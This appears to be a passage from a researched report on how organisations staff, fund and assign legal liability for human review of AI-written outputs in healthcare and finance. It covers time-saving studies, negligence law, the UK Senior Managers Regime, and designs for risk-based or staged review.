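Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an estimated saving of 26% when its instructions described what good replies contain. The estimate for a small model trained on the health system's own messages was 25%. When the team used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the estimated saving was only 24%.

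That last result makes the others harder to interpret. A doctor given a colleague's sensible reply would probably send it with a few changes, even if they would have written something different. The method counts nearly all such differences as work, so it may exaggerate how much editing doctors would do. But it leaves out the time they spend checking the sentences they keep.

It also counts adding a sentence the same as deleting one, although deleting is usually quicker. This matters most for the questions the drafts left out. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special instructions or training did so in 2% of their drafts. These models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. A doctor can delete an unnecessary assessment in a second or two, but working out what to ask the patient takes longer, and the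 draft doesn't help with that.

By a rough calculation, a 26% saving might amount to little time. The clinicians' replies in that test averaged 70 words, which take 105 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. Typing 26% less would save about 27 seconds, but reading a 110-word draft at 240 words a minute takes about as long. On these assumptions, the doctor has saved no time even before checking the draft against the patient's record. The software could still save time if the draft helps the doctor decide what to say, which often takes longer than typing it.

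Only a trial that times clinicians can settle how long review takes. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) notes that the researchers plan to measure actual editing time in later work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor at Dartmouth Health who worked on the study, told the university that he does not foresee portals answering patients without a clinician's review. If he is right, health systems will keep paying for review time no matter how good the drafts get.

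### Doctors who checked everything

Review can use up the time AI was expected to save, even when reviewers change very little. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to review 24 AI-written reports for patients with chronic diseases. Each report described how well the patient was keeping to their treatment and what they should do next. A doctor typically needs at least 15 minutes to write one by hand.

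Doctors rated the time saved at an average of 4.79 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant no different from writing by hand. The team had designed the software to make checking quick by fitting the whole report on one page, placing each section next to a chart of its data, and letting doctors edit any sentence in place. Doctors changed an estimated 8.3% of the content on average. They raised one minor concern, which they corrected, and found nothing that endangered a patient.

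Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". The doctors remained answerable for every report, so they checked each one in full, however accurate the draft was. In the break-even formula, a more accurate draft reduces correction time, *c*, but not reading and checking time, *r*.

The explanation is plausible, but the study is too small to establish it. The team relied on the doctors' ratings instead of timing them, and a doctor who finished in 13 minutes instead of 15 might still have chosen 5. The doctors' average ratings also differed, at 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38. The software had classed 14 of the 24 cases as urgent, which could also have made the doctors careful. Every doctor was accountable for every report, so the study can't show whether they would have checked less if someone else had been accountable.

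Banks face the same choice between reading a draft and verifying it. Suppose a bank drafts 40 suspicious activity reports a day, and each narrative takes three minutes to read but 25 to check against the case file. Reading all 40 takes 120 minutes, or a third of one person's day. Verifying them takes 1,000 minutes, or nearly three people's work. If the bank budgets only for reading, it has in effect decided that nobody will look for invented facts, even if its procedures require an investigator to validate every narrative.

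The time staff need to review AI outputs effectively is largely the time the software was supposed to save. A business case that includes both the protection review provides and the full saving therefore counts some of that time twice.

### Who gets the extra work?

Firms often give the oversight of AI to people who already have other jobs. A sales supervisor takes on AI-written emails, and a model validator takes on chatbots. In an October 2026 speech on AI in finance, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, named governance as an area where many firms still under-invest, according to The Paypers (2026). Her remark suggests that spending on oversight has lagged behind spending on the tools. It doesn't show how many firms have too few people checking outputs, because governance covers much more than reviewers' time, including the board's strategy and the monitoring of suppliers.

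Banks and insurers described one such shortage to the Bank of England at three roundtables in late 2025. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that firms' risk functions were approaching AI cautiously, which could delay its introduction. Possible reasons were a shortage of people who understood the technology and the wish to be able to prove that the firm had met its supervisors' expectations. Participants disagreed about whether so much caution was right. People waiting to launch a product may well see careful review as a bottleneck, so their complaints don't show that the reviews took too long.

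Some also said they could not keep validating models in their usual way as generative and agentic AI spread. The staffing formula shows why. If a bank has four validators who each work 48 weeks a year and need six weeks to examine a model, they can examine 32 models a year. If business units propose 90 new AI tools, the last will wait nearly three years. The bank can hire more validators, examine each tool less thoroughly, or use fewer tools.

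The queue of AI outputs awaiting review is likely to grow. Lewis Silkin reports that generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems in the 2026 survey of UK financial firms. In the 2024 survey, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of uses. The two surveys counted different things, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

More staff will not help much if they can't judge the software. The FCA expects compliance, risk and audit teams to have the expertise to challenge AI and the authority to intervene, and some may need training first, according to Mondaq. If each of the 11 reviewers in the first example spends one day a month learning how the software fails, the health system loses about half of one full-time reviewer's time.

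Reviewers' time can also affect how a firm classifies its risks. Mondaq suggests that a firm whose AI has little autonomy and substantial human involvement may be able to treat its use as fairly low risk. That rating may be reasonable when it is made, but if the firm later halves its reviewers' time, it reduces the human involvement that justified the rating and should repeat the assessment.

Hospitals in England have a similar problem with clinical safety officers. NHS organisations have an average of 1.1 officers each. If each officer works 360 minutes a day, a hospital trust has about 400 minutes of officer time a day for all its digital systems. An officer with that workload will struggle to find out how many errors doctors catch in an AI scribe's notes.

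### Cutting posts before measuring the saving

The greatest risk to review comes when an organisation cuts staff because it expects AI to save time. Consider a bank with 20 complaints handlers, who write 200 letters a day at 36 minutes each. A vendor says its drafting tool will halve the work, so the bank cuts the team to ten. In practice, checking and editing a draft takes 27 minutes:

| | Minutes per letter | Handlers needed |
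|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 36 | 20 |
| What the vendor promised | 18 | 10 |
| What happened | 27 | 15 |

The tool works, and the bank could have managed with 15 people. With ten, the handlers have 18 minutes for each letter instead of the 27 they need. Managers notice a late letter more easily than an unchecked fact, so the handlers will probably make up the nine minutes by checking less.

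The bank could have avoided this by timing its staff in a pilot before deciding how many it needed. The FCA already suggests that firms consider low-risk pilots before fully deploying a tool, although its aim is to find problems early. A pilot used to plan staffing should include ordinary staff on busy days as well as volunteers who like the software. It should also measure the detection rate, because measuring only speed will favour the reviewers who read least.

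### Who pays for review time?

The department that saves time with AI is often not the one that has to check the results. Suppose a broker's marketing team writes 40 emails a month at 45 minutes each, and the registered principal, who works in compliance, spends 15 minutes approving each one. With AI, the team needs only nine minutes per email and sends 200:

| | Marketing's hours per month | Compliance's hours per month |
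|---|---|---|
| 40 emails without AI | 30 | 10 |
| 200 emails with AI | 30 | 50 |

Marketing produces five times as much with the same staff, while compliance needs another 40 hours a month. If the compliance budget stays the same, the principal has three minutes for each email instead of 15. Charging marketing for the principal's time would be sensible, because it would give the team a reason to send fewer emails or submit better drafts. The firm would have to make sure that marketing could not use its budget to pressure the principal into approving emails.

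Doctors in clinics often do this review in their own time. Hu and colleagues write that messages to doctors rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic, that the increase has persisted, and that the workload often extends beyond normal working hours. If a clinic earns its income from visits, a doctor who spends the evening checking drafts brings in no extra money. The clinic's accounts may show the licence fee as the software's only cost, because nobody has recorded the doctor's time.

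Some health systems have tried to recover the cost by billing patients or their insurers under new codes for electronic visits. AI makes these charges harder to justify, because patients may object to paying for a message that software wrote. Where the fee depends on how long the doctor spends, a faster reply may also bring in less money, which can weaken the incentive to save time.

If carefully reviewing a claim would cost a health insurer more than it could save, as was probably true of Cigna's nerve-test claims, the insurer will pay the claim unless it can deny it without such a review. A law requiring genuine review would therefore probably lead insurers to pay more small claims, which would benefit those patients but could raise premiums for everyone.

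Vendors rarely pay for any of the staff time that review takes. A company that charges per draft earns the same whether the reviewer spends ten seconds or ten minutes on it. Buyers could instead negotiate a price based on how much staff time the drafts save, but they would first have to measure that saving.

### Small firms and rural hospitals

A small organisation needs less review time but may find it harder to provide. A clinic with 60 drafts a day, at two minutes each, needs 120 minutes of review, or a third of one reviewer's day. It can't hire someone for only the scattered moments when messages arrive, so a nurse reviews the drafts between patients. When that nurse is ill, the drafts wait or go to a colleague who has never learned the software's weaknesses.

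The FCA examined 15 fast-growing asset managers, wealth managers and payments firms between July 2025 and March 2026 and found that dependence on a few people deserves attention. The Legal 500's *FCA Findings On Early-Stage And High-Growth Firms* (2026) says succession planning, cross-training and knowledge sharing can help. It also advises firms to make sure their risk resources reflect their use of AI. Some of the firms put off new activities until they had strengthened their existing controls. Waiting is probably the best choice for a small broker that can't yet spare anyone to check an AI tool's work, even if it falls behind competitors for a while.

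The FCA wants controls proportionate to a firm's size, according to The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, and its October paper has a section for smaller firms on each of its three main subjects, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note. But a small firm can more easily justify having fewer committees than spending less time on each output, because a wrong refusal harms a customer of a ten-person lender as much as a customer of a large bank.

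Some tasks also take about as long in a small firm as in a large one. Someone has to learn how the tool fails, test it before use and read the vendor's update notices. If that takes 100 hours a year, it works out to less than a second per output for a bank producing 500,000 outputs and three minutes for a broker producing 2,000. A large bank can also negotiate with its suppliers for notice of model changes, as the FCA recommends, while a small broker will probably have to accept the standard contract.

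The cost of oversight may help explain why a few firms dominate AI use in UK finance. The ten largest users in the 2026 survey accounted for 62% of the systems that firms considered most important, according to Lewis Silkin. Large firms also have more money and data, so the cost of oversight can't be the only reason.

Rural hospitals could benefit a great deal from software that saves staff time, because they often struggle to recruit. The Dartmouth study is somewhat encouraging for them because its small model keeps patients' data in the building and did almost as well as the best commercial model. But the team trained it on about 144,000 of the health system's own conversations and held workshops with 13 doctors and nurses to establish what a good reply contains. A hospital with a few dozen beds doesn't have enough messages or staff to do the same.

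A smaller hospital could borrow a model from a larger one, but would still need to check that the model worked for its own patients. Seegmiller and colleagues warn that their results come from a single rural health system and may not apply where patients and ways of working differ. Their health system had not yet adopted language models in its clinics, so they couldn't test the drafts on live messages.

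A small hospital can still run a useful test by having its nurses answer 100 routine messages, with AI drafts for a randomly chosen half, and recording how long each reply takes from opening the message to sending it. A test this small would miss a time saving of a few seconds but would probably detect one large enough to justify changing the rota. If it finds no such saving, the hospital has good reason to keep its staff and save the licence fee.

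## Who answers when an approved output causes harm?

When a faulty AI output harms a patient, the patient's lawyer will usually start with the clinician who approved it. If a faulty output harms a UK bank's customer, the regulator can also pursue the executive who runs the part of the business that used it. Holding executives accountable matters because they often decide how much time reviewers get, which reviewers rarely control.

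### When a doctor overrides or follows the software

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard the law expects, and caused the injury by doing so. In England, a doctor meets that standard under *Bolam* (1957) if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what they did. Under *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also be logically defensible. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies both tests to AI.

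Suppose the doctor in the thyroid case that Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe overrides the AI tool's flag, and the nodule turns out to be cancer. The mistake alone doesn't make the doctor negligent. A court would ask whether responsible specialists could have read the ultrasound the same way, and whether the doctor had a sensible reason for overriding the flag.

Berz argues that doctors have no duty to follow a tool merely because it is more accurate on average. Berz would impose that duty only if the tool is lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the NHS, has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made its recommendation. Even then, the doctor may depart from the recommendation but should have an explanation for doing so. This is a proposal for how courts should reason, and they may not adopt it.

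A high accuracy figure can make an override look worse than it was. Berz describes a mammogram test that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. If 1% of 1,000 women screened have cancer, the test flags nine who have it and about 89 who don't. If the thyroid tool performed like this, a doctor who overrode every flag would be right about 91% of the time, but the patients who sued would come from the other 9%. That record would not be a complete defence, because a 9% chance of cancer may well justify a biopsy.

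A doctor can also get into legal trouble by agreeing with an AI tool. In another of Berz's examples, a tool fails to flag a brain tumour, the doctor orders no more tests, and the delay causes irreversible harm. If NICE had recommended the tool and the doctor used it as intended, relying on it would normally count as reasonable. That protection weakens if the tool was never validated for patients like this one, or if the history and lab results pointed the other way. If a mistake could cause grave harm and the tool gives no reason for its answer, the doctor may have to check it with conventional tests. Pye (2026) reports in *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* that the organisations that defend UK doctors in negligence cases say more bluntly that a doctor can't use faulty AI as a defence and should treat it as "just another tool".

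Either way, the doctor needs their own reason, preferably in writing. A doctor who accepted a recommendation after 20 seconds probably has neither a reason nor a record of one.

Missing records can also hurt a hospital. In one English case that Berz discusses, an employer had not carried out legally required noise assessments, so the court looked more favourably on the evidence of the worker who sued. In another, the court refused to draw a conclusion from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it. If the woman with the painful knee says she told her doctor about the aspirin, the AI scribe's recording would settle the matter. If the scribe has deleted it, the deletion could count against the hospital, but it may not if the hospital had no duty to keep the recording.

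### What hospitals and developers owe

In England, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. A patient who proves that a hospital doctor was negligent can therefore collect damages from the hospital. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, point out that such a claim still depends on finding the clinician at fault.

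The patient can also sue the hospital for its own failings, such as poor training, but this requires more evidence. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that buys a sepsis detection tool, tells its doctors to check the tool's suggestions instead of making full assessments, and gives them more patients. The doctors soon approve everything. If a patient dies because of a suggestion, the doctor who approved it may take part of the blame, even though the clinic designed the workflow.

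Suing the developer is harder still. The patient has to identify a defect in software that even experts may not fully understand, and prove that it caused the injury. The product liability law in England and Wales dates from 1987, and Lawton and colleagues list several gaps in it:

- Software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product.
- Courts judge a defect as of the time of supply, so a bad update a year later may not count.
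- A producer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given what was known at the time.

The EU has rewritten its product liability directive to cover software. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but they don't change the law in England and Wales.

Vendors also use contracts to limit what they owe. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece by a physician who sat on expert panels for the Texas Medical Board, quotes typical disclaimers, including "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions". Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability. If a hospital pays £60,000 a year for a tool and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover at most 3% of a £2 million settlement from the vendor, even if the software was entirely to blame. The patient never signed the contract, so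 its terms generally don't prevent the patient from suing the vendor. But they can stop a clinician or hospital that has paid the patient from recovering the money from the vendor.

### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks", who absorb the legal consequences of AI recommendations they had little control over. They compare the clinician to a driver who has to take over from self-driving software. In many Tesla collisions, the software gave up control less than a second before impact.

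The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, much of the blame fell on operators who were struggling with automated systems.

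Toro-Tobon and colleagues apply a similar argument to the rule that a clinician must approve AI outputs, which the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization recommend. The rule lets powerful tools reach patients sooner, on the assumption that a doctor will catch the errors. In effect, it makes doctors the final guarantors of the software's safety, although they are already short of time and often can't see how the software works. In the thyroid case, a doctor who overrides the tool risks being held liable if the tool was right, while the developer doesn't have to justify anything to the patient.

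*Clinician in the AI Loop*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, calls clinician review a "crutch" that lets manufacturers move risk from their products to their users. Lawton and colleagues note that software that only supports a clinician is also cheaper and quicker to bring to market than software that makes a diagnosis.

The argument is strong on developers' incentives, since developers gain twice from the doctor's signature. It is weaker on money, at least for employed doctors, because a hospital that pays for its doctors' mistakes has a financial reason to give them enough time, whoever the court finds at fault. That reason is weaker in the United States, where many doctors who work in hospitals are not employees and carry their own insurance.

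Even when an employer covers the financial cost, a doctor can still face a professional investigation. Lawton and colleagues also warn of depression, anxiety and suicide among clinicians involved in serious errors. Clinicians often cope by learning what went wrong, which is difficult when nobody can explain the software's answer.

Radiologists are divided over who should take legal responsibility when AI contributes to harm. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take it, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

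### How mock jurors judge radiologists

In the United States, juries usually decide whether a doctor who goes to trial was negligent. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some participants heard nothing about AI. Others learned that an AI tool had also missed the abnormality, or that it had found it. AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, gives the main results in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*:

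| | Found the radiologist liable for the brain bleed | Found the radiologist liable for the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both rows. It is fair to blame someone more for missing an abnormality after a correct warning, but jurors usually don't hear how many false warnings the radiologist had rightly dismissed. When the researchers told participants that half of the tool's flags were false, the share who found the radiologist liable for the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Radiologists therefore have a legal as well as a clinical reason to find out how often their software is wrong.

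A second experiment varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. Its 282 participants considered the case of an emergency patient whose brain bleed the radiologist missed although AI had correctly flagged the scan, according to the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. Participants were significantly more likely to side against a radiologist who had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, than against one who had read it twice, as AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) puts the difference at almost 50%. The second reading didn't help this patient, so participants were apparently giving credit for effort. A hospital that requires only one reading may save time but expose its radiologists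 to more blame.

These radiologists had all disagreed with AI that was right. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) also tested cases in which a doctor agrees with the AI and the patient still comes to harm. In the study's scenario, a hospital's AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, and her doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. She was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The study included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts instead of juries.

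| AI recommended | Doctor | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups judged a doctor who rejected standard advice more harshly than one who accepted it. When the advice was nonstandard, accepting and rejecting it got similar ratings, though the study could rule out only a medium or large difference. The US results match those of an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

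Tacconelli and colleagues see this as good for medical AI, because fear of a lawsuit needn't stop doctors from following its recommendations. But it is a problem for anyone relying on doctors to catch the software's errors. If disagreeing can raise a doctor's legal risk and agreeing seldom does, doctors have a legal motive, on top of automation bias, to accept the recommendation.

All of these participants read short written cases, without hearing from lawyers or competing experts or deliberating with other jurors. Most radiology malpractice suits never reach trial, although lawyers settle them partly by guessing what a jury would do.

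Real judgments offer little to compare with the experiments. A review of US lawsuits over software errors, excerpted in Ethical Psychology, describes the signals from case law as "somewhat faint". In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals, over the accuracy the company had advertised, not over a summary that a clinician had approved. The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth do concern approved outputs, but they are unresolved.

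### "Reasonable steps" in UK finance

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager at a bank, insurer or similar firm has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can act against the manager for failing to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, can fine managers or ban them from the industry. A manager who took reasonable steps is not liable merely because the firm broke a rule.

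There is no separate senior manager role for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the heads of operations and risk, but doubts that other managers could avoid responsibility by saying those heads are responsible. If AI helps a firm decide insurance claims, the manager in charge of claims may have to answer for the results.

The law firm also applies the rule to a hard case. A senior manager approves a tool that did well in a pilot, after hearing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. Customers get the same result as before in 95% of cases, but the tool fails badly in the other 5%, which would affect 2,000 people at a firm with 40,000 cases a year. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable.

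A manager who learned in the second week that one case in 20 was going badly wrong would have a far weaker defence if they left the tool running than if they paused it.

The nearest precedents involve older technology. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check a supplier's assurances that it was ready for the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's accuracy figures without testing them takes a similar risk.

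### The demand for clearer guidance

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said that UK regulators were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI in finance. It wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance senior managers need. Witnesses had told the committee that some managers struggled to assess tools whose workings they couldn't see. According to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), some firms consider it too burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand, but the FCA thinks it reasonable to expect managers to understand the risks.

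The Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that they were taking a "wait and see" approach, replying that existing rules already apply to AI, as Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach to AI* (2026) reports. The law firm Linklaters adds that firms would in effect have to treat new guidance as rules, on top of the many they already follow.

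The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), which its board commissioned from the executive director Sheldon Mills, came out in July and lists seven recommendations. One is to adapt regulation as AI becomes more autonomous, which includes clarifying how senior managers can show they took reasonable steps, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. No firm had asked the review to change the accountability model, but firms said clearer guidance would give them more confidence to try new uses of AI.

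The FCA's good-practice paper followed in October. According to The National Law Review, it says that managers should take reasonable steps to understand and mitigate AI risks in their areas, and seek information and expertise where they need it. This largely restates the test. The lawyer David Rundle wrote in November that the paper shines "little light" on what the FCA expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Brusnahan's *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach* reports that the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, had asked for clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight".

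The critics have a point. A manager whose staff approve 10,000 AI-written letters a month still can't tell from this guidance whether rechecking 50 of them is enough. The FCA has a reason to be vague, since firms would probably recheck only the number it named. But without setting a number, it could still publish worked examples of evidence that did and didn't satisfy it. The regulators are already going into more detail on cyber risk. Guidance they proposed in November will shape how supervisors judge managers' reasonable steps after an attack, according to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026).

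Enforcement could also settle what the test means. As of July 2026, no enforcement case had set a precedent on senior managers' oversight of AI, according to *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* by the recruitment firm FD Capital. In October, lawyers expected the FCA to crack down on failings at more than 200 firms, according to Davidson's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* (2026). Legal 500 explains that the FCA also plans to apply its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. This would give the regulator more cases to act on.

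### When US regulators charge a compliance officer

In the United States, a compliance officer's personal liability depends largely on whether that person had supervisory duties. According to FINRA's 2022 notice on chief compliance officers, its supervision rule applies to them only if the firm gave them such duties and they failed to carry them out reasonably. The firm can assign these duties in its written procedures or less formally, such as when its president asks the officer to supervise a particular team. Since a 1992 case about the investment bank Salomon Brothers, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has taken a similar approach, asking whether the person had enough responsibility, ability or authority to affect the conduct of the employee who broke the rules.

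The reasoning is that someone who can only give advice can't stop a colleague from ignoring it. Suppose an AI-written email promises investors "a steady 6%". If the chief compliance officer wrote the advertising policy and a sales supervisor approved the email, the supervisor answers for it, but the compliance officer would answer for it if they had approved it as a registered principal. A firm that puts its compliance officer "in charge of AI" should therefore say whether this includes the power to block an output, because that power can bring liability.

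FINRA also considers whether charging the compliance officer would be fair. It counts in the officer's favour if the firm provided too few staff, overloaded the officer with other duties, or defined the supervisory role badly. In a negligence case, the court looks mainly at whether the doctor's care was reasonable, and an overworked doctor can't count on similar allowances.

A compliance officer can also be liable without supervising anyone, by taking part in the misconduct, misleading regulators, or failing almost completely to do the compliance job. Anti-money-laundering officers are particularly exposed because the law gives them duties of their own. In 2017 Thomas Haider, former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, agreed to pay $250,000 and stay out of compliance work at such companies for three years. The government had accused him of failing to cut off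 outlets that the company had reason to believe were involved in fraud.

The case closest to AI review involved U.S. Bank, which had capped the number of alerts its monitoring software produced, partly because it had too few staff to investigate them. In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the resulting violations despite warnings from staff. The penalty was for an executive who could have changed the cap and the staffing, not for the analysts who reviewed the alerts they received.

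### The executive or the person who signed

Suppose managers at a UK lender and an English hospital both halve review time, and a reviewer at each then approves a harmful mistake. At the lender, the FCA can question the senior manager responsible for lending about who approved the cut, what they knew about error rates, and what they did when complaints rose. At the hospital, the patient's lawyer will probably begin with the doctor, because the doctor's negligence is the easiest to prove. The hospital's decision to cut review time may come up only if the lawyer has the money and evidence to pursue it.

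English hospitals name a clinical safety officer who approves the safety case for each system. But that officer rarely controls clinic schedules or budgets, so the role isn't equivalent to a senior manager's.

The comparison makes finance look somewhat better than it is, because the Senior Managers Regime punishes executives but doesn't compensate the people harmed, as negligence law does. A customer wrongly refused a loan gets nothing from an executive's fine and has to seek redress from the firm. The FCA's conduct rules also apply to most of a firm's staff, so a loan officer who approves refusals without reading them isn't immune. Regulators can also act against the company alone. In 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over allegations that included unfair lending through its AI models.

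Still, finance has the clear advantage of naming the responsible executive before anything goes wrong, which gives that person a reason to ask how many errors reviewers catch and to keep a record of the number.

### Does personal liability make people careful?

People who have something to lose tend to check more. The doctors who reviewed AI-written reports for Zhang and colleagues read each one in full, apparently because they remained answerable for it. Personal liability also affects executives who wouldn't be troubled by a company fine. A firm that saves £5 million a year by cutting review and expects to pay £1 million in fines still gains, but those savings wouldn't compensate a manager for being banned from the industry. The Mills Review makes this case for the Senior Managers Regime, under which "individuals, not firms, remain personally accountable".

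The threat only works on someone who can respond by being more careful. A doctor with a full waiting room can't spend another five minutes on each draft, but can agree with the software, order an unnecessary biopsy, or stop using the tool. Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to switch it off, which would also deprive patients of its correct advice. Fear of punishment can make staff hide mistakes that the organisation needs to know about. The Treasury Committee heard that executives' worries about personal liability may also be holding back the use of AI in some areas.

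The better case is for matching liability to control. A radiologist who had ten minutes for a scan and never opened it should be held responsible. If the hospital allowed only 20 seconds, the hospital and the managers who set that limit should carry most of the blame. If a vendor's update broke the tool without warning, the vendor should carry most of it. Courts can already divide responsibility among several defendants, but in medicine the patient needs the most evidence against those least directly involved in care.

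Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for insurance schemes in which clinicians and developers share the cost of harm from AI. This would avoid part of the problem, and patients might then get compensation without having to prove exactly who was at fault. To encourage care as well, insurers would have to charge more to developers whose tools fail often and to hospitals that leave their doctors no time to check.

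## How can review be redesigned?

An organisation that can't give reviewers time to check every output properly can have them concentrate on the riskiest outputs, check everything at first and less later, or read a random sample. It can also make outputs easier to check, or have a second AI look for faults. Most of these methods have little evidence to support them so far.

### Sorting outputs by risk

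Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, describes five roles that a person can have as AI takes over more of a task. The review's examples from risk and compliance work include these:

| Level | The person's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An analyst asks AI to summarise a customer's identity file |
| 2 | Collaborator | An investigator and AI build a money-laundering case file together |
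| 3 | Consultant | AI sorts alerts and proposes which to escalate, within limits that people set |
| 4 | Approver | AI investigates suspicious activity and drafts the report, and an analyst approves the filing |
| 5 | Observer | AI pursues investigations and adapts how it detects crime, while people watch for declining performance |

At the home-care agency, a person gathered the evidence and the software only wrote it up. At Level 4 the software also gathers the evidence, so an analyst who approves the report without having investigated is even less likely to spot an invented fact.

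Mills predicts that firms will automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and will keep human approval or escalation for work such as complex complaints and suspected fraud. The review proposes no specific rule changes, as the law firm CMS's *The Mills Review* points out.

Sorting can make better use of scarce time. Take the health system that drafts 2,000 messages a day, 100 of them faulty, and suppose that 20 of those faults could seriously harm someone. It has 1,000 minutes of review time a day, which takes about three reviewers if each has 360 minutes a day for review. Reviewers can spend 30 seconds on every draft, or software can pick out the riskiest 500 for them to read for two minutes each. As before, assume that reviewers catch 30% of faults in 30 seconds and 60% in two minutes. Assume also that the 500 drafts contain 40 of the faults, including 16 of the serious ones:

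| | Skim all 2,000 | Read the riskiest 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts nobody reads | 0 | 1,500 |
| Faults caught | 30 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Serious faults caught | 6 of 20 | about 10 of 20 |

Sorting catches fewer faults in total here but more of the serious ones. It loses that advantage if half or more of the serious faults end up in the pile that nobody reads.

Software could easily rate a serious case as low-risk, because serious cases often look routine. The woman who wrote to her doctor about nausea was taking a common drug for acid reflux and asking about a common symptom. Software would probably have rated her message low-risk, even though she might have been pregnant.

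Reversibility is also harder to judge than it sounds. A lender can reverse a wrongful credit card refusal only if someone notices it, and the customer may assume the refusal was correct.

### Releasing a system in stages

In October 2026 the startup Nolla Health began offering AI-written acne prescriptions to adults in Utah, which set aside its rule requiring a licensed prescriber. The app analyses photos of the patient's face and their medical history, scores the acne, and chooses among eight treatments that go on the skin. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how physicians check its work:

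1. For the first 100 patients, they review each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. For the next 400, the app sends the prescription itself and a physician reviews it afterwards, in weekly batches.
3. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve each prescription in the pilot's first stage. To advance, the company must show that physicians agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and that the AI never missed a "hard stop", such as pregnancy or severe acne, for which the patient should see a doctor. If a severe adverse event occurs, physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

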